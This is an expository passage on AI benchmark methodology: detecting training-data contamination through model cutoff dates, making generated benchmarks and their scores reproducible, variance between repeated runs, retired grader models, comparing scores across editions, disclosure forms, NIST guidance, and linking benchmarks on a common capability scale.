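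Experts also think of checks that models omit. For 28 existing scenarios, von Arx and colleagues compared the generated exploits with ones written by security specialists. The generated exploits marked more than twice as many solutions insecure, often because they tried more kinds of attack. But they missed 164 solutions that the specialists' exploits caught, most often because the specialists checked the database for plain-text passwords, which the lead models never suggested. The comparison also revealed human mistakes, including two faulty tests in the human-written benchmark.

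Expert judgement is less consistent than statistical checks such as correlations. AutoBaxBuilder's reviewers all agreed on an exploit's coverage in only 23% of cases, and BenchBench's two raters agreed on little beyond the absence of fatal flaws. Several reviewers should therefore judge the same items separately before they discuss them. Reviewing still takes much less time than writing. Von Arx and colleagues estimate that it takes 15 minutes to check a generated scenario and three hours to build one by hand. A team with limited time can start with the items that the statistics flag and those that every model fails, but it also needs to review a random sample of the rest to estimate how many faults the statistics missed.

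## Testing whether fresh items removed the contamination

Items can be correct, fair and good at separating models and still be contaminated. Developers of live benchmarks usually look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) was the first large study to use cutoffs this way, treating those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a natural experiment. Without further evidence, the comparison isn't enough to show that a model had seen some of the earlier items, which developers infer when the later score is lower, or that contamination is not a problem, which they often conclude when there is no drop.

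### LiveCodeBench and its dated problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case, collected problems from regular programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and recorded the date of each contest. Evaluators can use these dates to restrict the comparison to problems published after a model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff. The model writes a program for each problem, and the grader runs it on about 17 tests.

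The paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, and some models scored much lower on the newer ones. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, around its training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

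Harder contests probably don't explain the DeepSeek result, because GPT-4 Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff predates every problem in the set, had no comparable drop. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level, which suggests that DeepSeek's training data included many LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder. Codestral's drop is much weaker evidence of contamination, because chance alone could produce a gap of nearly nine points if each month had a similar number of problems.

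Dated problems help only while new ones keep being added. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the latest public edition in July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, so a model released in 2026 may have trained on all of them. The benchmark is also saturated. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September with 90.52%, and about 30 other models are within five points. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), from a different team, continues the idea with problems from CodeForces and two international programming competitions.

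### Separating exposure from difficulty

Later items may be harder, a problem that also affected SWE-rebench's comparison with SWE-bench Verified. Whether the overall score falls or rises on later items can also depend on the proportion of easy ones. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published research findings, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the model's cutoff and 42.1 on later ones. Its score rose from 28.7 to 33.7 on medium tasks and from 12.2 to 20.1 on hard tasks.

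A second model with a different cutoff can help separate the two explanations. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Items before Model A's cutoff | Later items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, earlier cutoff | 62% | 48% | −14 points |
| Model B, later cutoff | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

Model B's cutoff comes after both groups of items, so it could have seen all of them. Its five-point fall is an estimate of how much harder the later items are. Model A could have seen only the earlier group. The *difference-in-differences* is (62 − 48) − (60 − 55) = 9, which leaves nine points that exposure might explain. This reading depends on three assumptions:

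- Without any change in exposure, the later items would have lowered both models' scores by the same amount. This fails if, for example, the later contests include more geometry and Model A is worse at geometry.
- Model B gained as much from seeing the later items as from seeing the earlier ones. Older items have had more time to spread online. If Model B gained more from them, its own fall is partly an exposure effect, and nine points is too low.
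- The cutoffs are right. If Model A had seen some of the later items, nine points is again too low.

With 200 items in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same item, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about −1 to 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true nine-point effect, an evaluator would need about 470 items in each group, more than the 400 in the whole first edition of LiveCodeBench.

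If the comparison model had seen neither group, as was probably true of GPT-4 Turbo, the second assumption is unnecessary. But such models are usually older and weaker, which makes the first assumption less plausible. Xiao and Cheng (2026) ran into this problem in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* when they grouped models by whether they could have seen a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, all 12 could have seen nine of the 11 benchmarks. In a larger set, the few models that could not have seen a benchmark were old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the items.

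*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the comparison, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured the squared error of each predicted probability, so a lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

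DeepSeek's error rose by about 0.09 while GPT-5.1's hardly changed, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the rise. DeepSeek's training data may have included the outcomes, or more of the news leading up to them. The model had this advantage despite an instruction in the prompt to use only knowledge from before 2023.

### Different questions from the same papers

Finding no drop is ambiguous too. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that take more than five steps to solve. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. The team tested eight models, two each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on the final 1,643 questions.

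Scores did not generally drop after the cutoffs. All eight models did better on the later physics questions, and six did better on the later mathematics questions. The average gain was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all eight models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results. If so, easier questions could have hidden a drop caused by contamination.

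The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 papers in the same collection. For each paper, o4-mini removed five meaningful terms from the abstract, and the model under test had to supply them. For a paper on the convergence of random processes, the model-written question asks for a formula that guarantees a sequence will stay almost constant over a certain stretch, while filling the first blank only requires naming the kind of process the paper studies. The table gives the change in accuracy after each model's cutoff, in percentage points.

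| Model | Model-written, physics | Model-written, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

The drops on the fill-in-the-blank questions are small, although Zhang and colleagues call the contrast sharp. With 2,000 blanks, each drop has a margin of error of at least four points. Under one of the other two scoring methods, Llama 4 Scout's score rises by half a point instead. The evidence is stronger on a second set of abstracts, from the papers behind an earlier benchmark called RealMath. On that set, the scores of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

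Next, o4-mini rewrote the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first edition, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the method of solution. For instance, a problem about finding two numbers that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the familiar drop on the original problems but no clear drop on the rewritten ones. The paper presents this result in a graph without giving the numbers, and it doesn't include the DeepSeek models, which had the clearest drop in the original study.

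In a third test, o4-mini reworded multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia but left the answer options unchanged. GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6, while GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a gain of 2.8. Some drop should remain in a test like this, because a model that has learned about an event can answer however the question is worded.

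### Whether rewriting removes memory or hides it

The models may have memorised the original wording and failed to recognise the rewritten problems, in which case the rewritten version would give a fairer score. Or they may still benefit from their training data in a way that comparing scores by date can't detect. A model trained on many problems of one type does better on both old and new examples, so its score doesn't drop at the cutoff. Changes in difficulty can also hide a drop.

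If rewriting lowers scores on the older problems to the level of the newer ones, the models had probably relied on the original wording. If it raises scores on the newer problems instead, it may just have made them easier.

Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and ranked a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 31 of 40 cases and in the top three every time. For model-written questions, it ranked first in seven cases and in the top three in ten cases.

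Rewriting therefore weakened the link to the source but did not remove it. A random ranking would put the source first once in 10,000 attempts. However, a high ranking may partly reflect shared wording, and it doesn't show how much the paper raised the model's score.

Xiao and Cheng's study provides stronger evidence because it includes models that an earlier team had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test items scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase, after adjustment for the same gap in a clean model. The adjustment matters because paraphrasing can make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

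Models trained on *paraphrased* test items had no such advantage on the originals, but they scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly generated items of the same kind. So rewriting can remove much of the benefit of memorised wording, but it does not detect models that learned the same content in other words, as in soft contamination. The first explanation seems more likely for LiveCodeBench, where scores dropped near the cutoffs, but the flat scores do not show that the rewritten problems are free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that the absence of a drop does not show the absence of contamination.

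Contamination matters less for rankings if it helps every model equally. Among 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng found a rank correlation of 0.997 between scores on original and paraphrased items. Paraphrased items would not reveal any advantage from training on reworded items, but the correlation with newly generated items was still 0.972. Forecasting may be different, because models with later cutoffs have more of the answers in their training data. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the correlation between rankings on all 208 questions and rankings on 94 clean ones was only 0.53. Part of that disagreement could be due to chance, since the clean set was small and about half of its questions were new.

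### Uncertain cutoffs and small months

Because training can continue after the main run, a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023. When told in a prompt that its cutoff was November, the model correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It might have guessed, because the press had already discussed a November visit. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, treating the model's release date as the cutoff.

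A model's knowledge can also end *before* the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had reliable knowledge only up to September 2023, although its stated cutoff was in mid-2024. The true cutoff can also differ between sources within one model, which *Dated Data* (2024) traces to faulty removal of duplicates and to old text in new web crawls. If the true cutoff is later than the stated one, the model has seen some of the supposedly new items, and if it is earlier, some of the supposedly old items were new to the model. Both errors make the two groups more alike, so the measured drop can be smaller than the real one.

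Monthly scores are noisy. Suppose Model A's 48% came from solving 24 of 50 items in one month. The 95% interval is 0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or about 34% to 62%. The difference between two such months has a margin of error of 19 points, so chance could explain the whole fall from 62% to 48%. LiveCodeBench's 235 LeetCode problems average only about 18 a month, which is enough to detect DeepSeek's large drop but not a drop of ten points.

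The newest models often have the fewest test items from after their cutoffs. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models scored at least as high on items from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones. The paper takes this as a sign that contamination is unlikely, but GPT-5.4's score of 77.8% on the later items is based on three items.

### When an edition counts as uncontaminated

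An edition can be uncontaminated only with respect to particular models, and dates are the best evidence that it is. Every item, its source document and the event that settled its answer should date from after the model's release, and the model's developer should not have updated it since. The benchmark's developers also need to check that an item isn't an old problem reused in a new contest, the concern that motivated AntiLeakBench. If the model has tools, transcripts should show that it didn't look up the answers. Even then, the model may have been trained on the format, so "no known exposure to these items or their sources" is more accurate than "uncontaminated".

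If some items are older than the model's release, evaluators need statistical evidence, and a non-significant difference is not enough. They should decide in advance how large an effect they would tolerate and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Estimating the effect to within two points under the worked example's assumptions would take about 4,700 items in each group, more than four times LiveCodeBench's total. Evaluators should also show, as Xiao and Cheng did, that their method detects contamination in models deliberately trained on the test.

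Chance is often the wrong baseline for detecting contamination. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, apparently because its guesses happened to match the periods of strong growth. A newer model's score of 0.60 on the same quarters would therefore not be evidence of memory. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing models on the same items with models that cannot know the answers.

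Few benchmarks could meet this standard. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's success rates in the earlier and later periods differed by only 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). The paper notes that the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and it does not call the benchmark contamination-free.

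## Making a generated benchmark and its scores repeatable

A fresh edition is of limited use if only its developers can get reliable scores from it. A second team might want to do any of four things: recompute the published scores from saved outputs, rerun the same models on the same edition, regenerate the items with the same pipeline, or test whether the conclusions hold on a new edition. Each requires records that the original team has to save as it works.

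| What the second team does | Records it needs | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes scores from saved outputs | Responses, verdicts, reference answers, item weights, scoring code, rules for missing answers, seed for the statistics | Nothing, if the rules are complete |
| Reruns the same models on the same edition | Item hashes, container images, pinned dependencies, prompts, model and grader identifiers, sampling settings, limits on turns and tools, traces of the original runs | Chance, and changes to models, graders or websites |
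| Regenerates the items | Pipeline code, designer model and prompts, filters, a copy of the sources, seeds | The items, unless a program produces them from a seed |
| Tests the conclusion on a new edition | All of the above, and the original conclusion with its margin of error | Items, their difficulty and the models still available |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A *container image* preserves a whole software environment, and a *pinned dependency* is a library fixed at an exact version. A *seed* is a number that makes a random generator repeat the same sequence. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of a run.

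### What a manifest can preserve

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting test with unusually full records and 300 questions about events that have already happened. Models can search the web, but the search tool returns only results dated before the day of the outcome, and a second language model removes any result that mentions something later. Fifteen models, in 27 configurations, answered every question three times.

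The release includes a manifest, a file that lists the hashes of the source data and the scoring rules. The rules cover details such as the order of the answer options. For example, in a question about which book series will be nominated for a Hugo Award, a saved answer of "D" means the October Daye series only if the options stay in their original order. A second team also needs to know that questions are worth one, two or three points and that a refusal scores zero. Other records contain each run's settings, each model's searches and answers, and the figures behind every table.

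These records are enough to recompute the scores, but they don't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. Ma and colleagues point out that a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but can't show whether a website or model has changed. Their results come from 45 batches of runs, and they cannot tell whether a provider updated a model between batches. The filter model also differed between batches.

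A smaller experiment removed one source of change by saving search results and replaying them to four models. With the date restriction but no content filter, the models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher than with both. A second team that left out the filter could therefore change a score by more than the 11.0 points that separated the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main test. Some of the difference came from leaked outcomes, but the filter also removed legitimate evidence, such as schedules of future events.

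Recomputing a benchmark's scores requires more than the raw outputs. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open models to extract the structure of the same prompts several times. Some prompts were measured in more than one batch, so the study needed a rule for which result to keep. Two reasonable rules, applied to the same outputs, gave different scores for four of the eight models and changed the main figure by seven points. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as relative, but the code treated it as absolute. Results counted as stable in 80 of 98 cases under one reading and 50 under the other. Publishing the analysis code along with the outputs would let others find such discrepancies.

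### Twenty-three runs of one configuration

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score can vary between reruns. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an agent has to find and use software tools. In 23 full runs of the same configuration, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

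Suppose two models are three points apart and vary this much. The number of runs of each, *n*, that makes the gap equal to two standard errors is:

- standard error of the gap between two averages: 5.4 × √(2 / *n*)
- condition: 3 = 2 × 5.4 × √(2 / *n*)
- result: *n* = 2 × (2 × 5.4 / 3)² ≈ 26

Comparing two models therefore takes 52 runs, or 4,940 task attempts. Even then, if the true gap were three points, the measured gap would be less than two standard errors in about half of such comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the evaluator would need about 51 runs of each model. With a single run of each, the weaker model would score higher about one time in three.

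Some of the variation comes from the agent, which can take different steps each time, and some comes from the grader. In every run, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task, and a model then judges the agent's work against it. The same work can therefore pass with one list and fail with another. The benchmark includes human-written steps, but the default software uses them only when the model fails to produce key points. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not measure the grader's share of the variation, which would require grading the same saved runs repeatedly.

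Random variation that is independent between tasks may not explain the whole spread in scores. At an average of 69.4% on 95 tasks, it can produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and less if some tasks nearly always pass or fail. The measured standard deviation of 5.4 points could exceed this limit by chance, since it comes from only 23 runs. But a tool server that stopped working could also have lowered many results in the same run. Repeating the benchmark within one afternoon would not average out a fault that lasted all afternoon.

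Developers can reduce the variation by writing the grading criteria once and storing them with the item. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of building phone apps, uses fixed programs that operate the finished app and check its behaviour. Its best configuration scored between 56.2% and 60.8% in three full runs. That range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points, half that of LiveMCPBench. However, three runs give only a rough estimate, and OpenHarmony Bench's 153 tasks also reduce the noise.

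A fixed grader can also make the same mistake every time. In one task from the benchmark τ²-bench, a customer cancels two flight bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader rejects any answer without the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. Across four benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts, including 40 of 200 on a benchmark that doesn't use a language model as a grader.

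Harness Lab saves traces, pins the benchmark's code and compares runs task by task. It can retry tasks that failed for temporary reasons and merge the new results with the old. Evaluators should decide beforehand which failures qualify, because retrying wrong answers as well would inflate the score.

### Why a model name does not identify a fixed system

A rerun may use a different system even when the model's name is the same. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidates and sent identical requests the next day. The model returned the same ranking for only 78 of them, although its name and everything else the service reported about itself had not changed.

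The team repeated the requests in ten sessions over two days. A typical pair of sessions agreed on 80.5% of rankings when both ran on the same day and 80.0% when they ran on different days, so an overnight update was probably not the cause. Four providers showed similar instability, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. A likely explanation is that providers process many users' requests together in batches. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks and everything after it. Zhu and Zhang could not confirm this from outside the providers' systems.

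They propose that evaluators state how precisely they can identify the model they tested:

- **L0, the model name only:** the score describes how the service behaved during the test.
- **L1, a dated version fixed by the provider:** the model's weights stay the same, but the software that runs them can change, and identical requests can still get different answers.
- **L2, a copy that the evaluator runs:** the evaluator records a hash of the weights, fixes the hardware and software versions, and uses calculations designed to give the same result for any batch size.

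Many careful evaluators stop at L1 and assume it is enough. Some services also return a "fingerprint" that identifies the system behind a response, but a matching fingerprint did not guarantee matching results. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed during the test, yet only about 88% of rankings matched. OpenAI's fingerprint had 19 values in one day, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than responses with different ones.

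L2 did better, with 98.7% of properly formatted rankings matching on a quiet server. When eight other streams of requests ran at the same time, agreement fell to 89.3%, only slightly above the best of the commercial services. This test covered one model on one machine, but it shows why evaluators should check repeatability under realistic load.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a grader that only decides between pass and fail. A ranking of ten counts as different if just two candidates swap places, and many of the candidates were almost tied. The sessions agreed on the order of any two candidates about 98.6% of the time. A long agent task may be more sensitive, because one changed word early in the task can lead to a different search or command.

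Evaluators should also save the model name that the service returns with each response, since a general name can start to refer to a newer version. They need to check that the service applies the settings they request, too. One service exceeded a limit on response length 39-fold, and another did not allow temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### When a grading model disappears

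Providers also withdraw models. Four of the eight that Sarkar tested were gone within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun the full study. Others can still recheck much of the analysis using the 293 saved outputs.

Losing a grader model affects the scores of every model it would have assessed. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks in which language models grade replies to people seeking mental health support. MentalBench's original grader, GPT-4o, was still available and gave nearly the same results as before. MentalChat16K's original graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, were no longer available, so the team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same replies.

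Both new graders gave lower scores on nearly every measure. The largest drops were in empathy, active listening and understanding of the whole situation, while scores for safety and open-mindedness changed less. If a developer graded last year's model with GPT-4 Turbo and this year's with GPT-4.1, the newer model could appear less empathetic even if its replies were just as good.

Rankings were more consistent than scores. Sprigler and colleagues also graded the MentalChat16K replies with three sets of graders, each using its own benchmark's criteria. Of the ten models, the same one ranked first and the same one ranked last with all three sets, and no model's rank differed by more than two places. The best model may therefore stay the same under a different grader even when the average scores change.

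The cheapest precaution against losing a grader is to save every response. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a grader, the benchmark's developers can have both the old and new graders score the saved responses and publish the difference for each criterion. They pay for the grading but do not have to run the tested models again. An open-weight grader would remain available, but someone has to keep suitable hardware to run it. Sprigler and colleagues used one to four graphics processors for each of their open models.

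### Comparing scores from different editions

Replacing items protects against contamination but makes new scores no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. Suppose Model A scored 60% on a benchmark's spring edition and Model B scores 55% on its autumn edition. If the autumn items are ten points harder, Model B is the better model. Ma and colleagues raise this objection to live forecasting benchmarks, where the questions and the information available online both change between rounds.

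Rerunning the pipeline has the same problem, because it usually produces a new edition of the benchmark rather than a copy. A program can fill a template with the same numbers if it starts from the same seed, but a designer model may write different questions even from identical instructions, and its provider may withdraw it. For software tasks, a copy of the pipeline also has to include installation recipes like those in SWE-rebench. The realistic aim is a set of similar quality and difficulty. On new tasks for Meta's cohort C2, for example, the models ranked in the expected order, but some of the gaps between them were narrower.

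The simplest remedy is to freeze each edition and compare scores only within the same edition. *OpenHarmony Bench* labels its first edition v1.0 and dates it 31 July 2026. Later results should name the edition, the version of the grading scripts and coding agent, the model, the environment and the run settings. Freezing an edition takes little work, because only new models need testing. But the tasks, tests and reference solutions are public, so future models may train on them, and comparisons with older models will become less fair.

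Another option is to run older models on every new edition. If Model A scores 50% in autumn, then Model B is five points ahead on the same items. This doesn't require keeping old questions secret for reuse, but the reruns cost money. In OracleProto, one pass through the 300 questions cost between $0.22 and $64.74 per configuration, or about $317 for all 27 configurations, not counting searches and filtering. A team could save money by rerunning only a few open models that it hosts itself, but the change in difficulty for those models may differ from the change for stronger ones.

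Developers can also reuse some items from one edition in the next. Comparing how hard models find the shared and new items helps put both editions on one scale, and statistical methods for linking separate benchmarks use the same idea. Shared items need no extra runs, but they have more time to leak because they stay in use longer. If newer models have learned them, the new items will look harder than they are, and the adjustment will give those models too much credit. Developers also need enough shared items, because with 50, the standard error of a model's score on them is about seven points.

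With delayed release, developers keep an edition private while it is in use and publish it when they replace it, as LiveBench planned to do with its latest questions. Outsiders can eventually check the items, but not while the scores matter most. The developers have to pay for all the testing or charge for it, and a company that hosts its own model can still record the questions. Publishing a hash of the private items on the first day would at least let others confirm later that nobody had changed them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a government version of private testing, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs models on unseen data.

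OracleProto reuses old questions, but tests a model on a question only if the model's training cutoff is before the question's last permitted search date. All 27 configurations currently qualify for all 300 questions. The latest search limit is 20 September 2026, so a model with a later cutoff could not take any of them. Models with cutoffs between March and September could take only some, and a fair comparison would have to use the questions open to all the models.

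No method can ensure that a new edition of a benchmark reproduces a ranking that was uncertain in the original. In OracleProto, Claude Opus 4.6 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 3.4, so a new edition that reversed their order would not contradict the first. When Sarkar repeatedly drew new samples from the same prompts, the lowest-ranked model stayed last 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time.

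### A disclosure form for each score

Some of this information should accompany every published score. The form that Angulo and colleagues designed has four fields:

- **Strata:** results for relevant groups of items, such as common and rare diseases, with the number of items in each.
- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the limits on effort, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose between attempts.
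- **Contamination controls:** a separate status for each of the five types of contamination, which can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate new items or have only the finished set.

An evaluator who writes "unknown" on the form should say whether nobody outside the company could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. This makes the form practical for closed models, because outside evaluators can rarely verify what those models were trained on.

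One example is a benchmark on genes and disease. The items stayed private, so the evaluator marked direct contamination as controlled. The source reports are public, so derivative contamination is not controlled. The evaluator also turned off network access, reviewed the transcripts and marked acquired contamination as controlled. Under the form's rules, that entry should be "unknown", because nobody monitored from outside whether the model stayed in its test environment. A program that checks completed forms flags the mistake.

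The two outside coders who applied the five contamination types to published documents also checked for the form's other fields. They read 41 documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports). For the first capability score in each, they recorded whether the document reported each piece of information fully, partly or not at all. The disclosure rates below cover the 38 documents left after exclusions. The agreement figures cover 29, because the coders had discussed some of the others during training. Kappa measures agreement between the coders, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

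| Information | Reported fully | Reported at least partly | Coders gave the same code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
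| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. Most mentioned the harness or budget but left out details a second team would need. Angulo and colleagues had expected system cards to report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers do, but found the opposite. A system card may cover dozens of tests and have little room for each.

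The low agreement makes the exact percentages uncertain. The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination mostly reflect how rarely documents mention them. The disagreement on strata and elicitation budget is more worrying, because it affected more than half of the documents. One reason may be that the coders were sometimes reading about different tests, since they named the same first benchmark in only 25 of the 35 documents that both included. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because when one coder coded five documents a second time, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

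Evaluators should find it easier to fill in the form for their own work than to code other people's documents, because they already know their harness and budget, but Angulo and colleagues have not tested this. The form also leaves the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty to other reporting standards, so a completed form would not show a spread like LiveMCPBench's.

### Official guidance

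Official guidance on these questions is new and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

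*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network is a group of government bodies whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. Prompts and settings need not always match, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If evaluators adjust a prompt or grading guide after seeing results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Evaluators should also check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

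This advice would prevent some of the problems with changing graders, but the document does not cover how to build a benchmark or interpret its results. It also leaves most of the difficulties specific to testing agents to other guides. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points to a stricter rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible.

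A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, analyses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that accounts for differences between items as well as between models. The method estimates generalized accuracy, NIST's term for a model's expected score on the wider population of questions like those in the test. It also separates the sources of variation, which can help an evaluator decide whether to add runs or items. More runs help when a model's answers to the same items keep changing, while more items help when the score depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

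## Pooling, repairing and shrinking existing benchmarks

Developers of a new benchmark edition have to find its errors, rerun older models on it and show that its scores are repeatable. Researchers can avoid much of this work by using existing tests. They can combine published scores, correct bad items, ask each model only the questions that reveal most about it, or replace a costly test with a cheap one that ranks models the same way.

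### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Companies rarely run new models on the tests of three years ago, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect them through models that took both old and newer tests. Their formula uses the same curve as item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of items:

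*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

This made-up example has four models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% |
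| Model 3 | 62% | Not tested |
| Model 4 | Not tested | 73% |

The scale needs a zero and a unit, so let the old benchmark have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula then gives Model 1 a capability of 1.0, Model 2 a capability of 2.0 and Model 3 a capability of 0.5. Model 2 scored 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.0. Model 1 is one unit below that difficulty and scored 12%, so the benchmark's slope is 2. Model 4 scored 73%, so its capability is half a unit above the difficulty, at 2.5. Models 3 and 4 never took the same test, but the formula places Model 4 two units above Model 3 and predicts that Model 4 would score 92% on the old benchmark.

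The two models that took both tests link them to a common scale, so an error in either model's scores affects the capability estimates for the other models. If Model 1 had memorised some of the old answers, lowering its score to 62% to correct for this would raise Model 4's estimated capability to 2.75, even though its own score had not changed.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, leaving 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. No set of values matches so many scores exactly, so a program finds the values that minimize the squared errors, usually within seconds. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

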